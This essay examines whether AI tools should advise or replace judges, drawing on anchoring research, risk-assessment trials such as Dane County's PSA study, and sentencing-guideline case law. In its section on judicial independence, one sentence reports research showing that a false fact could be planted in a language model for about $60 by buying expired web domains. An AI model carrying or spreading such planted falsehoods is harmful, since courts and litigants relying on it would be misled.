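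Kieffaber (2026), who cites Unikowsky's test in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, removes the question of accuracy by imagining a new country in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them without error. A citizen can describe what she plans to do and learn from the model whether it is legal. If she goes ahead and the state prosecutes her, the answer will be the same. She doesn't need a lawyer to guess what a judge might think, and her freedom doesn't depend on which judge hears her case.

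Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a statute, ought to welcome Judge.AI because the purpose of their approach is predictability. Some American legal rules would stand in the way, such as the ban on advisory opinions (rulings about disputes that have not happened), but he thinks these rules exist to limit human error and would serve no purpose without it. He argues that anyone who still objects must be relying on a moral view, which textualists say judges should keep out of the law.

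This is a useful thought experiment because it makes defenders of human judges give a reason other than the machine's mistakes. It is weak on facts, because Judge.AI applies the law to facts that someone submits, and many trials are about what happened. Eric Loomis denied taking part in the drive-by shooting, and skill at reading statutes would not reveal whether he was telling the truth. Kieffaber also assumes that the words of a law have one correct meaning for every situation. Coan and Surden (2025) write that the seeming neutrality of language models recalls the old dream of taking human subjectivity out of judging, which they trace back at least to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

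Delay may lead more courts to let machines decide cases than any theory does. Karin Schwartz (2026), a California trial judge, writes in *Beyond chatbots* that she has about 930 civil cases and a third of one research attorney's time. A federal district judge might have 350 cases and several law clerks. She expects AI to add to the load by making it cheaper to sue. A tenant who waits years for a ruling may reasonably prefer a prompt decision from a machine.

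Schwartz wants courts to discuss "adjudicative AI," which could go as far as proposing rulings, but she insists that a human judge remain responsible for every final decision. Courts can still gain some speed this way. In a trial of an AI assistant in Pakistan, districts where a moderate share of judges were trained to use it resolved about 6% more cases, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. A machine that decided cases by itself could achieve a much larger gain, so delay remains an argument for letting machines decide.

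### Consistency between judges

Consistency matters for fairness as well as accuracy. If two people with the same record commit the same offense, it seems wrong for one to go to prison and the other to go home because their cases went to different judges. Using a single model in every court could prevent this, and the model could take account of far more details than a sentencing guideline does.

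Letting an algorithm decide would make decisions consistent across courts only if every court used the same model with the same settings. Montana's matrix and Dane County's old grid, for instance, treat identical scores very differently.

Language models can also contradict their own decisions. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models of differing skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups then decided who should win. When the researchers reversed the order of the two sides in some of the tests, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them, depending on the model.

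These cases were deliberately hard, and Wills notes that the order of evidence influences human judges too. A court could also run a model with the evidence in both orders and treat a disagreement between the results as a warning. Better models may be less sensitive to order, so the order effect does not rebut Kieffaber's argument.

A model that answers consistently also repeats its mistakes. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 language models with people on 25 legal questions about what counts as reasonable. The models broadly agreed with the people, but their answers varied less and tended to favor the government and corporations more. They also occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. A judge who leans toward corporations affects the cases in her own courtroom, and her colleagues' rulings make the leaning easier to see. If every court used a model with the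 same leaning, there would be no rulings without that leaning for comparison.

Courts can reduce unfair differences in sentencing and still leave the decision to the judge. They could use a model to flag sentences that are far out of line with those in similar cases, and ask the judge to explain them. That would catch many of the unfair differences, and the judge could still keep an unusual sentence if she had a good reason for it.

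### A hearing from someone who can be persuaded

A fair hearing requires a decision-maker who might change her mind. Suttle and Lillis add that she must form her own view and not just side with the better lawyer. In their experiment, they assigned AI advocates to sides at random, so an advocate's skill should have made no difference to a judge that looked only at the merits. The stronger advocate still won 58% to 71% of the time on average, and the best advocate beat the worst between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

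Good lawyers sway human judges too, so these figures don't show that models are worse. A model unaffected by the advocates' skill isn't necessarily better, because it may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis suspect that some of the models that seemed hardest to persuade were choosing partly at random.

Better models could overcome all these flaws, but many people think courts owe a defendant a hearing whether or not it makes the result more accurate. In *R v Cesan*, an Australian case in which the trial judge had slept through parts of the trial, Chief Justice French wrote that a court that appears not to pay attention to the evidence does not appear to be following the judicial process. People would object to the sleeping judge even if they knew the verdict was right. They could make the same objection to a flawless machine if nobody in the court had considered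 what the defendant said.

This argument works only if processing a file is different from considering it. A language model processes every page, which an exhausted judge may not do, so the argument also counts against judges who rule on files they have barely read. Judges in a study from England and Wales said a human judge is sometimes vital to give people emotional closure and a sense of dignity. They may be right, but they were describing the value of their own work, and it would be better to ask litigants.

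### Giving reasons

Judges usually have to give reasons, which let the losing side see how the judge understood its arguments and help an appeal court find mistakes. A language model can write reasons too, but Posner objects that they may not be the reasons that produced its answer. He accepts that human judges have a similar problem, because how they justify a decision in public often differs from how they reached it.

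Writing reasons also improves the decision. A judge who tries to explain a ruling may find that she can't justify it and change her mind. Justice Gillard wrote in *DPP v Harika*, another Australian case, that the obligation to state reasons "focuses the mind on the issues." If the judge picks a result and software writes the explanation, the court loses this check.

However, a perfect tool would not need the check. If its output also included an accurate account of how it reached its answer, the losing side and the appeal court would have most of what they need from reasons. The demand that reasons be the decider's own is therefore mainly an objection to current technology.

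### Independence from companies and governments

Judges should be independent of governments and powerful companies, and making decision-support tools more accurate would not guarantee that independence. A company that supplies a flawless model can later change it, and the judges who use it may not notice. Justice Perry of Australia's Federal Court has warned that foreign states could interfere with courts or spy on them through privately developed tools. A government could also use AI to increase political oversight of its own courts.

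Outsiders may have some influence over these tools too. A speaker at a panel covered by Harvard Law School described research by Google scientists in which as little as $60, spent partly on expired web domains, was enough to plant a false fact in a language model.

Human judges are not completely independent. Politicians appoint many of them, and voters elect judges in many American states. But anyone who wanted to change the decisions of a thousand judges would have to pressure each of them, and some would complain. Courts could get part of this protection by running their own copy of a model and testing every update before using it, though they would still depend on whoever paid for the computers.

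### Someone to answer for the decision

Chief Justice Niall of Victoria said in a speech that trust in courts depends on accountability, "a trait founded on a conscious human choice" (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2026). A judge who makes a bad decision may face reversal on appeal, public criticism or, in serious cases, removal from office, but software would have no stake in any of these consequences.

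A tool that never made errors would leave fewer occasions to blame anyone, but some cases are so close that neither answer is wrong. Posner wants a person to decide those cases, even by flipping a coin, "so we can argue about it."

Leaving the decision to a judge also does not always provide real accountability. Judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so someone who was wrongly jailed might do better suing a company that was liable for its product. A judge's signature also adds little if she had no real chance to spot the software's error, because the public would then be blaming her for a decision the software had made.

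### Law that can change

Judges sometimes change the law by deciding that an old rule no longer fits. The Victorian Law Reform Commission worries that AI systems trained on past decisions would repeat them, along with their biases, and stop the law from developing. Greater accuracy could make this worse, because a model that reproduces existing law more closely is less likely to depart from it.

Kieffaber would abolish case law and leave change to the legislature. This is coherent, but people would have to wait for a new statute whenever an unforeseen case came up. The need for the law to change matters most in the appeal courts. Very few of Schwartz's 930 cases will alter the law, so the need for change is a weaker reason to keep a human judge on routine disputes. However, most new legal arguments have to start in a trial court.

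### What is the punishment for?

Suppose a tool could predict with certainty that a woman who killed her abusive husband will never hurt anyone again. Someone would still have to decide whether she should go to prison, because punishment can also serve to condemn a wrong or deter other people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may weigh deterrence and retribution as well as risk, and that choosing the cut-off for "high risk" is a value judgment.

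In the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, a city could use the same predictions to reduce crime or to reduce the number of people in jail. The city cannot determine from the data which it should prefer.

Better technology seems least likely to weaken this argument, but the argument doesn't prove that a judge has to decide each case. A legislature could choose the purposes of punishment in advance and write them into a formula. Local teams already do something similar when they fill in a release matrix. The best reply is that no formula can anticipate everything that ought to matter, such as how the woman's years of abuse should affect her sentence.

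### Where does support become a decision?

All these rules allow some help, so their effect depends on what counts as help. This table lists tasks roughly in order of their involvement in the result, from least to most.

| Task | Where rules accept it | Where rules restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading a draft ruling | Victoria's Supreme Court | New South Wales bans generative AI for this |
| Building a chronology | Victoria's Supreme Court | New South Wales, if it involves analyzing evidence for a judgment |
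| Summarizing material | Victoria's Supreme Court, Hong Kong, New Zealand, England and Wales | New South Wales, as above |
| Legal research | Victoria's Supreme Court (as an aid), Utah | Hong Kong and New Zealand urge extra care; England and Wales advises against it |
| Legal analysis | New Zealand, with extra care | Hong Kong and England and Wales advise against it |
| Drafting a ruling | South Carolina, with human oversight and approval | New South Wales bans generative AI for formulating reasons |
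| Proposing an outcome | The EU, under its high-risk rules | Kerala bans using AI to arrive at findings or orders |

Court rules differ even on proofreading. New South Wales bars judges from putting any part of a draft judgment into a generative AI program, while the Supreme Court in neighboring Victoria lists proofreading as an acceptable use. The stricter rule has some basis, because software that rewrites a sentence for clarity can change its legal meaning. But it stops judges from using generative AI to catch a missing "not," an error that could do more damage.

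A list of tasks is also a poor guide to how much the software influences the result, because its influence depends on when the judge sees the output and what else she has read.

The Victorian guidelines deal with this better than a simple list would. They permit summaries, chronologies and research, but add that these uses "are not a substitute for reading and/or listening to evidence and submissions." Whether a use is acceptable then depends on what the judge still does herself. Niall described the court's pilots similarly, saying that the AI helps judges get through material and find it again, but they still do the reading. However, a judge with 930 cases may not have time for that reading, and the guidelines do not explain what she should do instead.

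In the example of the AI-drafted judgment that awards an airline passenger €400, the software has supported the judge's decision if she has read the claim and the airline's defense and could explain why €400 is right. Seeing that figure first may still have influenced her. If she has only checked the spelling, the software has decided the case. The passenger and the airline would receive the same document either way.

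## How can an advisory tool become the real decision-maker?

An advisory tool settles outcomes in practice, though not in law, when judges find it easier or safer to follow its output than to depart from it. A suggested number can pull a judge's own estimate toward it. A crowded calendar can leave her no time to check a score, and she may expect more blame for ignoring a warning than for heeding it.

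How often judges follow a tool is, on its own, weak evidence of whether it has become the real decision-maker. A judge and a good tool that use the same criminal record should often agree, and a judge who changes her mind because a score gives her new information is using the tool properly. The most useful studies examine how judges respond to numbers that contain no information, or to recommendations that add no new information about the defendant.

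### Anchoring on a number or a draft

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgment to stay close to a number or draft seen first. Suppose a tool suggests 18 months for a burglary. When the judge considers whether that could be right, she thinks of facts that would justify it, such as the broken door and an earlier conviction. She thinks the figure is a little high and settles on 16. If the tool had suggested 8 months, she might have thought first of the guilty plea and settled on 10, and in either case she would believe she had decided independently.

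*Blind or Biased?*, by the psychologist Englich (2006), describes the best-known test of this in law. Junior lawyers read a realistic file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They rolled dice and wrote down the result as the prosecutor's demand, in months. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the result was always three or nine. The lawyers then noted whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and chose a sentence. Although 79% said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, those who had rolled nine gave longer sentences.

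Practicing judges and prosecutors, with 13 years of experience on average, took part in a companion to the dice experiment. They read in the instructions that the demand was random, but it influenced them too. People sometimes mistakenly say that these experienced judges rolled the dice. The original paper, *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), reports both results.

Both experiments were small, with 52 participants in the dice experiment and 39 in its companion, according to *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues. The meta-analysis combines 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about three-quarters of whom had no legal training. Seeing a number moved decisions by an average of 0.58 standard deviations compared with seeing none. The average gap between people who saw a high number and those who saw a low one was 0.91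 standard deviations. After a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results, these figures fell to 0.40 and 0.62. Legal professionals seemed slightly less affected than other people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other research casts more doubt on the dice result than on anchoring in general. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis that is not limited to law, found a large effect overall but a reduced effect, or none, for random numbers. The dice experiment seems to have no published direct replication. According to *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, two careful attempts failed to replicate a more extreme claim, that numbers can anchor people who do not consciously notice them.

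The doubt about random numbers matters less for courts, because a recommended sentence is relevant and judges have good reason to take it seriously. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie found that misleading numbers affected damages and sentences in a series of studies that gave hypothetical cases to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges also gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, so the format of a tool's output could affect the result.

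The tool itself may also be susceptible to anchoring. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapted the dice experiment for Jev, an AI decision model. For dice totals of five and above, the sentence implied by Jev's answers generally rose with the total. If a court used such a model, an irrelevant number in the file could change the recommendation, which could then anchor the judge.

Drafts may have a similar effect, although these experiments tested numbers, not prose. At the March presentation on the Learned Hand tool in Los Angeles, two senior judges said it could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences they believe were affected by racial bias. The tool could draft a tentative decision on whether a petition should go forward. The court says the contract allows this use but that it has not begun. A judge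 who attended the presentation told CalMatters that courts might "get stuck to that initial analysis." A judge who read such a draft first might use the petition to check the draft for mistakes, and pay less attention to an argument the draft left out.

### Too little time to check

Anchoring distorts the judge's own assessment, but with automation bias she may hardly make one at all. Time pressure makes it tempting to rely on the tool instead. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how judges in Kentucky made bail decisions by phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer called a judge, described the defendant and the alleged crime, and could mention the risk level. The judge decided on bail in a few minutes.

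For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight state judges whose courts used the PSA. One said they would accept recommendations at either end of the scale and go back to the individual risk factors only for those in the middle. This is a sensible way to use a few minutes, because clear cases usually need less thought, but a mistake can make a case look clear. If a database adds another person's convictions to a defendant's record, the score may rise to 6, and this judge would be less likely to check the record and find the error.

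### What the eight judges thought they had to do

The judges in these interviews worked through hypothetical cases and explained their thinking aloud. Most described the PSA as a fairly small influence. One said they never looked at its recommendations in court, and another often set high bonds in sexual offense cases where it recommended release. A third paid most attention to the defendant's record but tended to adopt the recommendation when it was close to their own view, for the sake of consistency.

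One of the eight went further, saying that the court's trainers had asked judges to follow the recommendations so that researchers could test the tool, and that they often did so even when the conditions seemed a lot to ask of the defendant. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered the trainers telling judges that they kept the final say, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. A judge can therefore feel obliged to comply even when the court has written a clear rule about discretion, though a single judge's misunderstanding doesn't show how common the problem is.

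The judges who said they ignored the tool may have been influenced by it anyway. Yacoby and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them, and that judges may want to play down its effect to protect their independence.

The researchers also tried to show the judges when a recommendation depended on a single fact. For example, a report might show that the recommendation would have been less restrictive if the defendant had missed one hearing instead of two. All eight judges at first thought the defendant's record had changed. Once they understood that the change was hypothetical, they disregarded it, and one asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Ignoring hypotheticals is reasonable when judging a defendant, but it doesn't help a judge evaluate the tool. The judge could miss that one doubtful entry, such as a pending charge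 that prosecutors have since dropped, accounts for the whole difference between release and cash bail. Only one judge said that a very large jump would make them question the tool's calculations.

### Blame for ignoring a warning

A judge who is not at all persuaded by a tool can still follow it because she fears what will happen if she doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge rates the harm of detaining a defendant at 2 and the harm of a crime after release at 10. If she thinks there is a 15% chance of a crime, the expected harm of release is 1.5, so she releases him. At 20%, release and detention have the same expected harm, and above that she detains him.

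Now a tool labels the same defendant "high risk." If she releases him and he commits a crime, voters and reporters will blame her for ignoring the warning, which adds another 10 to her loss. She still puts his risk at 15%, but the expected loss from releasing him is now 3, so she detains him. She will release only people whose risk she puts below 10%.

A lenient recommendation can have the opposite effect by giving her someone to share the blame with:

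| Situation (all numbers invented) | Cost to the judge of a crime after release | She releases below |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 10 | 20% |
| She overrides a "high risk" label | 20 | 10% |
| She follows advice to release, which halves the cost to her | 5 | 40% |

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) formalize this argument. In their model, detention is a mistake only if the defendant would have behaved well, so the same numbers give thresholds of about 17% without the label and 9% with it. They show that the extra penalty makes the judge follow the tool too often and waste information that the tool lacks. For example, she may have heard in court that the defendant's sister will drive him to every hearing, but not dare to act on it.

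Before June 2011, court officers in Kentucky could already tell judges whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same. Decisions to release without money rose by about 50% in those two groups, which suggests that the recommendation itself influenced judges, beyond the information about risk.

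The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which Albright estimates they had already used in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points among people with minor charges and no risk factors, for whom a "low" rating gave judges almost no information.

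Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the judges' liability for a bad outcome. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's policy or avoid explaining a departure. Some of the judges' power over bail in Kentucky moved to elected legislators rather than to the software, because the legislators had decided what a moderate score should lead to. If a company chose the cut-offs, it would gain that power instead.

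*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterward, and there was little change in how many defendants misbehaved before trial. Judges might become harsher before an election even without a tool, so this does not prove that the recommendations caused the change. But officials can be blamed for departing from a risk assessment. Albright mentions the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal over low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

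### Reasons only for departures

Many systems require judges to give reasons when they override a recommendation but not when they follow it. The rule has a good purpose, since writing down a reason can expose a careless decision. But it makes overriding a recommendation more work than following it, and the judge has to do that extra work whether or not the defendant later commits a crime.

With the same invented numbers, suppose that explaining a release against the tool's advice takes effort worth 0.5. At a 15% risk, the total weighing against release is now 1.5 plus 0.5, the same as for detention. The added effort lowers the judge's threshold for detention from 20% to 15%, so she would detain people whose risk falls between those figures only to avoid explaining their release. The effect depends on how much work the explanation takes. In Kentucky, a judge could override the recommendation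 by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk," so the effort probably did little to deter overrides there. Asking for the same explanation whichever way the judge decides would remove the imbalance but take more time.

### Federal sentencing guidelines since Booker

American federal courts have worked with advisory numbers on a large scale for more than twenty years. The federal sentencing guidelines use a grid, much like a release matrix, with the seriousness of the offense on one side, the defendant's criminal history on the other, and a range in months in each box. Judges generally had to stay within the range until *United States v. Booker* (2005), when the Supreme Court held that binding ranges violated the right to a jury trial if they depended on facts found by a judge. The Court's remedy was to make the guidelines advisory.

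Judges still have to calculate the range and consider it before choosing a sentence. A judge who goes outside it must give specific reasons, and a large departure needs a stronger justification than a small one. Appeal courts may presume that a sentence inside the range is reasonable, but may not presume that one outside it is unreasonable. Under the guidelines, judges therefore start from a number and have to do extra work to depart from it.

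In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court considered whether advisory sentencing guidelines could increase a punishment. When Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud, the guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison. By his sentencing, the range had risen to 70 to 87 months, and the judge gave him 70. The Constitution forbids governments to increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it, but the government argued that a change in an advisory range could not have that effect. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed, writing for a majority of five that the guidelines still anchor the judge's decision. Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that they do not legally constrain the judge's discretion.

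Peugh only had to show that the higher range created a significant risk of a longer sentence, not that his judge would have been more lenient under the old range. Eric Loomis, by contrast, lost partly because his judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. A defendant who could show how a risk tool changes sentences in general might use *Peugh* to argue that the tool's advisory label should not be enough to defeat a challenge. But *Peugh* concerned an official range that judges had to calculate, and it involved a different part of the Constitution.

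Sotomayor, citing figures from the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, wrote that since 2007 judges had gone outside the range without a request from prosecutors in fewer than one in five cases. That count treats a lower sentence as compliant if prosecutors asked for it. The share of sentences actually inside the range fell from about 70% before *Booker* to a little under half ten years later. Making the guidelines advisory gave judges more freedom in practice.

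These figures cannot measure anchoring, since a judge who gives 60 months when the range begins at 70 has departed from it but may still have started from 70. Arithmetic mistakes provide better evidence. Albright recounts that Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases with miscalculated guideline recommendations and found that the errors, whether too high or too low, affected the sentences. The errors contained no accurate information about the cases, so the recommendations themselves must have influenced the results.

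Lawyers can check a guideline calculation, just as they can check a PSA score, and can appeal if the judge gets it wrong. The mistakes that study found still influenced sentences. Publishing a formula therefore helps only if somebody checks the result.

### Warnings to judges and their managers

Software can also flag judges who depart from it. Courts in Jiangsu, in eastern China, have used a system that compares a judge's proposed sentence with sentences in similar cases and issues a warning if the difference is too large. Senior judges can use these warnings to choose which cases to review. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that Chinese judges had to consult an AI system in every case and explain in writing any decision to reject its recommendation.

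Even when a tool's output is officially only a reference, a judge who thinks a thief deserves three months less than usual may have to defend the shorter sentence to the people who influence her promotion. She would have nothing to defend if she accepted the usual figure. Courts have a legitimate reason to flag unusual sentences, which may result from bribes or mistakes. Whether these warnings put improper pressure on judges depends largely on who sees them and what happens next. A private note prompting the judge to look again is much less threatening than a monthly ranking of judges by how far their sentences deviate from the usual figures.

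Monitoring can also backfire. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) discusses earlier studies in which police officers and legal professionals felt that new software could watch their work and limit their discretion. They responded by stalling or by making the data useless. If a court measures success by the adherence rate, its judges could therefore appear to comply while entering whatever facts produce the answer they want.

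Malaysia has tried a sentencing tool that seems to have left judges more freedom. Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, two states on the island of Borneo, began using it in 2020. It suggests sentences for drug possession and rape based on earlier cases. Reuters reported in 2022 that judges had followed its recommendation in about a third of cases, and that when they didn't, they sometimes gave lower sentences and sometimes higher ones. A defense lawyer, Hamid Ismail, argued that Malaysia's criminal procedure code does not provide for the use of AI in court.

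An advisory tool can influence judges even when they reject its recommendation, so a rejection rate of two in three can understate its influence. If a magistrate gives 12 months after seeing a recommendation of 10, the court can count this as a departure, even though she might have given 6 without seeing the recommendation. Measuring this effect would require comparing similar cases with and without the tool.

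### Loss of skill

A judge who stops assessing cases herself may become worse at it. At first she checks the tool's suggestions against her own view. As most of them prove reasonable, she checks fewer, and after some years she has had less practice in forming her own view. A strange recommendation then no longer looks strange to her, so she overrides the tool even less often. New judges who have always had the tool may never acquire the skill. The same could happen to a research attorney who corrects AI memos but rarely has to find the relevant precedents.

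Judges who rely on an algorithm could plausibly lose some of their own skill, but there seems to be no study that measures this. Yacoby and colleagues cite ethnographic research in which legal professionals resisted algorithms partly because they feared losing skills, which shows only that they worry about it. Judges may have less skill to lose in some areas than in others. When a judge detains a defendant, she never finds out whether he would have come back to court, so years of bail hearings may not have taught her much about predicting it. Weighing evidence or spotting a weak legal argument seems more likely to depend on practice.

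Judges' independent decisions can disappear along with their skill. If a sentencing tool learns from recent cases in which judges partly followed its earlier suggestions, its next version will learn partly from its own output. Its recommendations would then increasingly match judges' decisions, and the court might take this as evidence that the tool is accurate.

### Reusing a tool for other decisions

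Courts can also give a tool more authority by using it for something it was not built for. This often happens without a formal decision, because the score is already in the file and looks relevant to the next question. In *Loomis*, a tool designed for treatment and supervision became part of the case for prison. Similarly, suppose a PSA report from a bail hearing stays in the file until sentencing. The new-arrest score estimated whether the defendant would be arrested while waiting for trial, but the sentencing judge might read it as a forecast for the next ten years. Nobody would have tested the score for that purpose or told the defendant's lawyer at the bail hearing that it could affect the sentence.

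Generative AI makes this kind of expansion easier, because one product can draft almost any document. In emails that CalMatters obtained, Shlomo Klapper of Learned Hand proposed that the court in Riverside County start with a common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes." He also asked for a list of the motions that caused the most trouble. Among criminal cases, the court suggested those with the largest paper records, such as parole revocations and death penalty habeas petitions, in which prisoners challenge their convictions or sentences.

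Judges are least able to check a summary when the file is very long, and mistakes in those cases can do the most harm. An overworked court would understandably want help with a file of 10,000 pages, but good results on civil motions would be weak evidence of how the tool performs on a death penalty petition. Riverside's chief executive, Jason Galkin, told CalMatters that the court did not yet know whether it would expand the tool's use.

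### The tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

Judges can resist these pressures. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An early analysis by Pennsylvania's own sentencing commission suggests that a tool introduced there in 2020 had no effect on sentences.

Pruss interviewed 15 of the state's criminal court judges, as well as probation officers and commission staff, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Some called it "useless" or "a waste of time." The tool calculates the risk that a person will be convicted again, but the judge doesn't see the score. For people with a low or high risk, a small box shows "Additional Information," which means the judge should consider ordering a presentence report. For everyone else, it shows "NA."

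Pruss gives three reasons for the judges' indifference: counties' differing practices on presentence reports, poor communication with judges, and changes that the commission made after years of public opposition. Those changes also removed most of what might have pressured judges. The revised tool gave them no number to adjust from and no recommended sentence that a reporter could later accuse them of ignoring. Even supporters of risk assessment criticized the result, which offered judges almost nothing they could use.

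## What happens when real judges are given risk scores?

Seeing a risk score makes judges only slightly more likely to decide as it recommends. In two randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), showing it to judges raised agreement with its recommendations by about six percentage points. In the first trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, showing judges the PSA had no measurable effect on crime, missed hearings or time in jail.

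An average this small suggests that risk scores have not generally replaced judges' own judgment. Some judges may still depend on them heavily, or the scores may matter much more in certain kinds of case.

### How the Dane County trial worked

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff supplied the PSA printout only for even-numbered cases. Imai and colleagues explain that only the clerk knew which number came next, so a prosecutor could not steer a defendant into one group. Staff also calculated scores for the odd-numbered cases but kept them out of the courtroom. The researchers could therefore count how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation the judge had not seen.

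The prosecutor and defense lawyer had access to the printout in the same cases as the judge, according to a summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Some of the effect may have come through them. For example, a prosecutor who saw a new-arrest score of 5 might have pressed harder for cash bail, and the judge might have been responding to the prosecutor.

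*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statistical analysis. It covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and includes only each person's first arrest during the study. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. The judge could also order monitoring or drug tests, but the analysis leaves these out, so it would miss any effect of the PSA on them.

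The judge gave signature bonds at nearly the same rate in both groups, to 705 of the 943 people in the group without the PSA and 705 of the 948 in the group with it, because two changes canceled out. Both changes appear in the detailed counts in an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 11% after seeing it. Showing the judge the PSA therefore probably caused some people to have to pay and spared others from paying.

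### Did the decisions become more accurate?

The researchers counted two kinds of error. In the first, the judge gives someone a signature bond and the police arrest that person again. In the second, the judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The second kind is hard to count because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

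Random assignment offers a way around this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Because defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, that number should be about the same in both. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of these 75 without the PSA and to 58 with it, the number given unnecessary bail rises from 15 to 17. The researchers do not know the 75, but they can observe the 60 and the 58, and the difference between them gives the increase of two whatever the total is.

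With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of error or in the overall error rate. The same was true when they looked separately at white and non-white defendants, and at men and women. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, which makes a large improvement unlikely. They also found no clear sign that the judge became better at knowing when to override the PSA.

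An earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues suggested that the PSA made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men it rated as risky. They called this evidence only suggestive, and the sample included just 400 women.

### The final results

Danser and colleagues analyzed the completed trial after two years of follow-up and found modest but statistically significant shifts toward the PSA's recommendations. The shift was larger for some scores than overall. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the same score as the woman in the shoplifting example, signature bonds fell from 58% of cases to 45%. Cash bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%, while higher bail hardly changed.

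None of this had a detectable effect on later outcomes. Police arrested 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group for a new offense before their cases ended, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also found no significant differences in violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

The study's conclusion that the PSA did no harm is right for the outcomes it measured. But of every 100 people with a score of 5, about 13 more had to find money for bail, with no measurable improvement in public safety. Someone who borrows $500 for bail and leaves jail the same day still has to repay the loan, but adds almost nothing to the count of days in jail.

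Dane County stopped randomizing use of the PSA before it had these results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county memo, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, four years before the final report. This left the county without a comparison group after that date.

### Why did crime stay the same?

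Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, both as best guesses. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County. People with high missed-court scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones.

The other is that bail may do little to change how people behave. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either.

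As a rough estimate, if the PSA changed 6 decisions in 100, and bail could change the behavior of 5 people in 100, both would be true in only about three cases per thousand unless the PSA was very good at identifying those people. The trial could not have detected an effect that small. Even a judge who copied every recommendation might have left the crime rate unchanged, so the trial's finding on crime is weak evidence about whether judges depend on the tool.

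Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, take this argument further. A score like the PSA estimates what a person will do after release, but a judge who is considering bail needs to know what difference bail would make. They divide defendants into four groups:

- people who would stay out of trouble with or without bail
- people whom the police would arrest again either way
- people whom bail would keep out of trouble
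- people whom bail would push into crime, perhaps because of the financial strain

Cash bail improves safety only when it prevents someone from reoffending. A high score shows that a person is likely to reoffend if released, but not whether cash bail would prevent it. A judge who overrides an accurate score may therefore be making the better decision.

### The PSA alone against the judge alone

No court let the PSA decide cases alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even allowing for that uncertainty, it would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. They generally found no clear difference between the PSA and the judge in the number of people released and then arrested again.

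Whether the judge or the PSA did better overall depends on how bad each error is. If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest, the judge clearly did better. At lower ratios, the data do not show which did better. The researchers tried ratios from one-hundredth to 100, and the PSA did not clearly do better at any of them.

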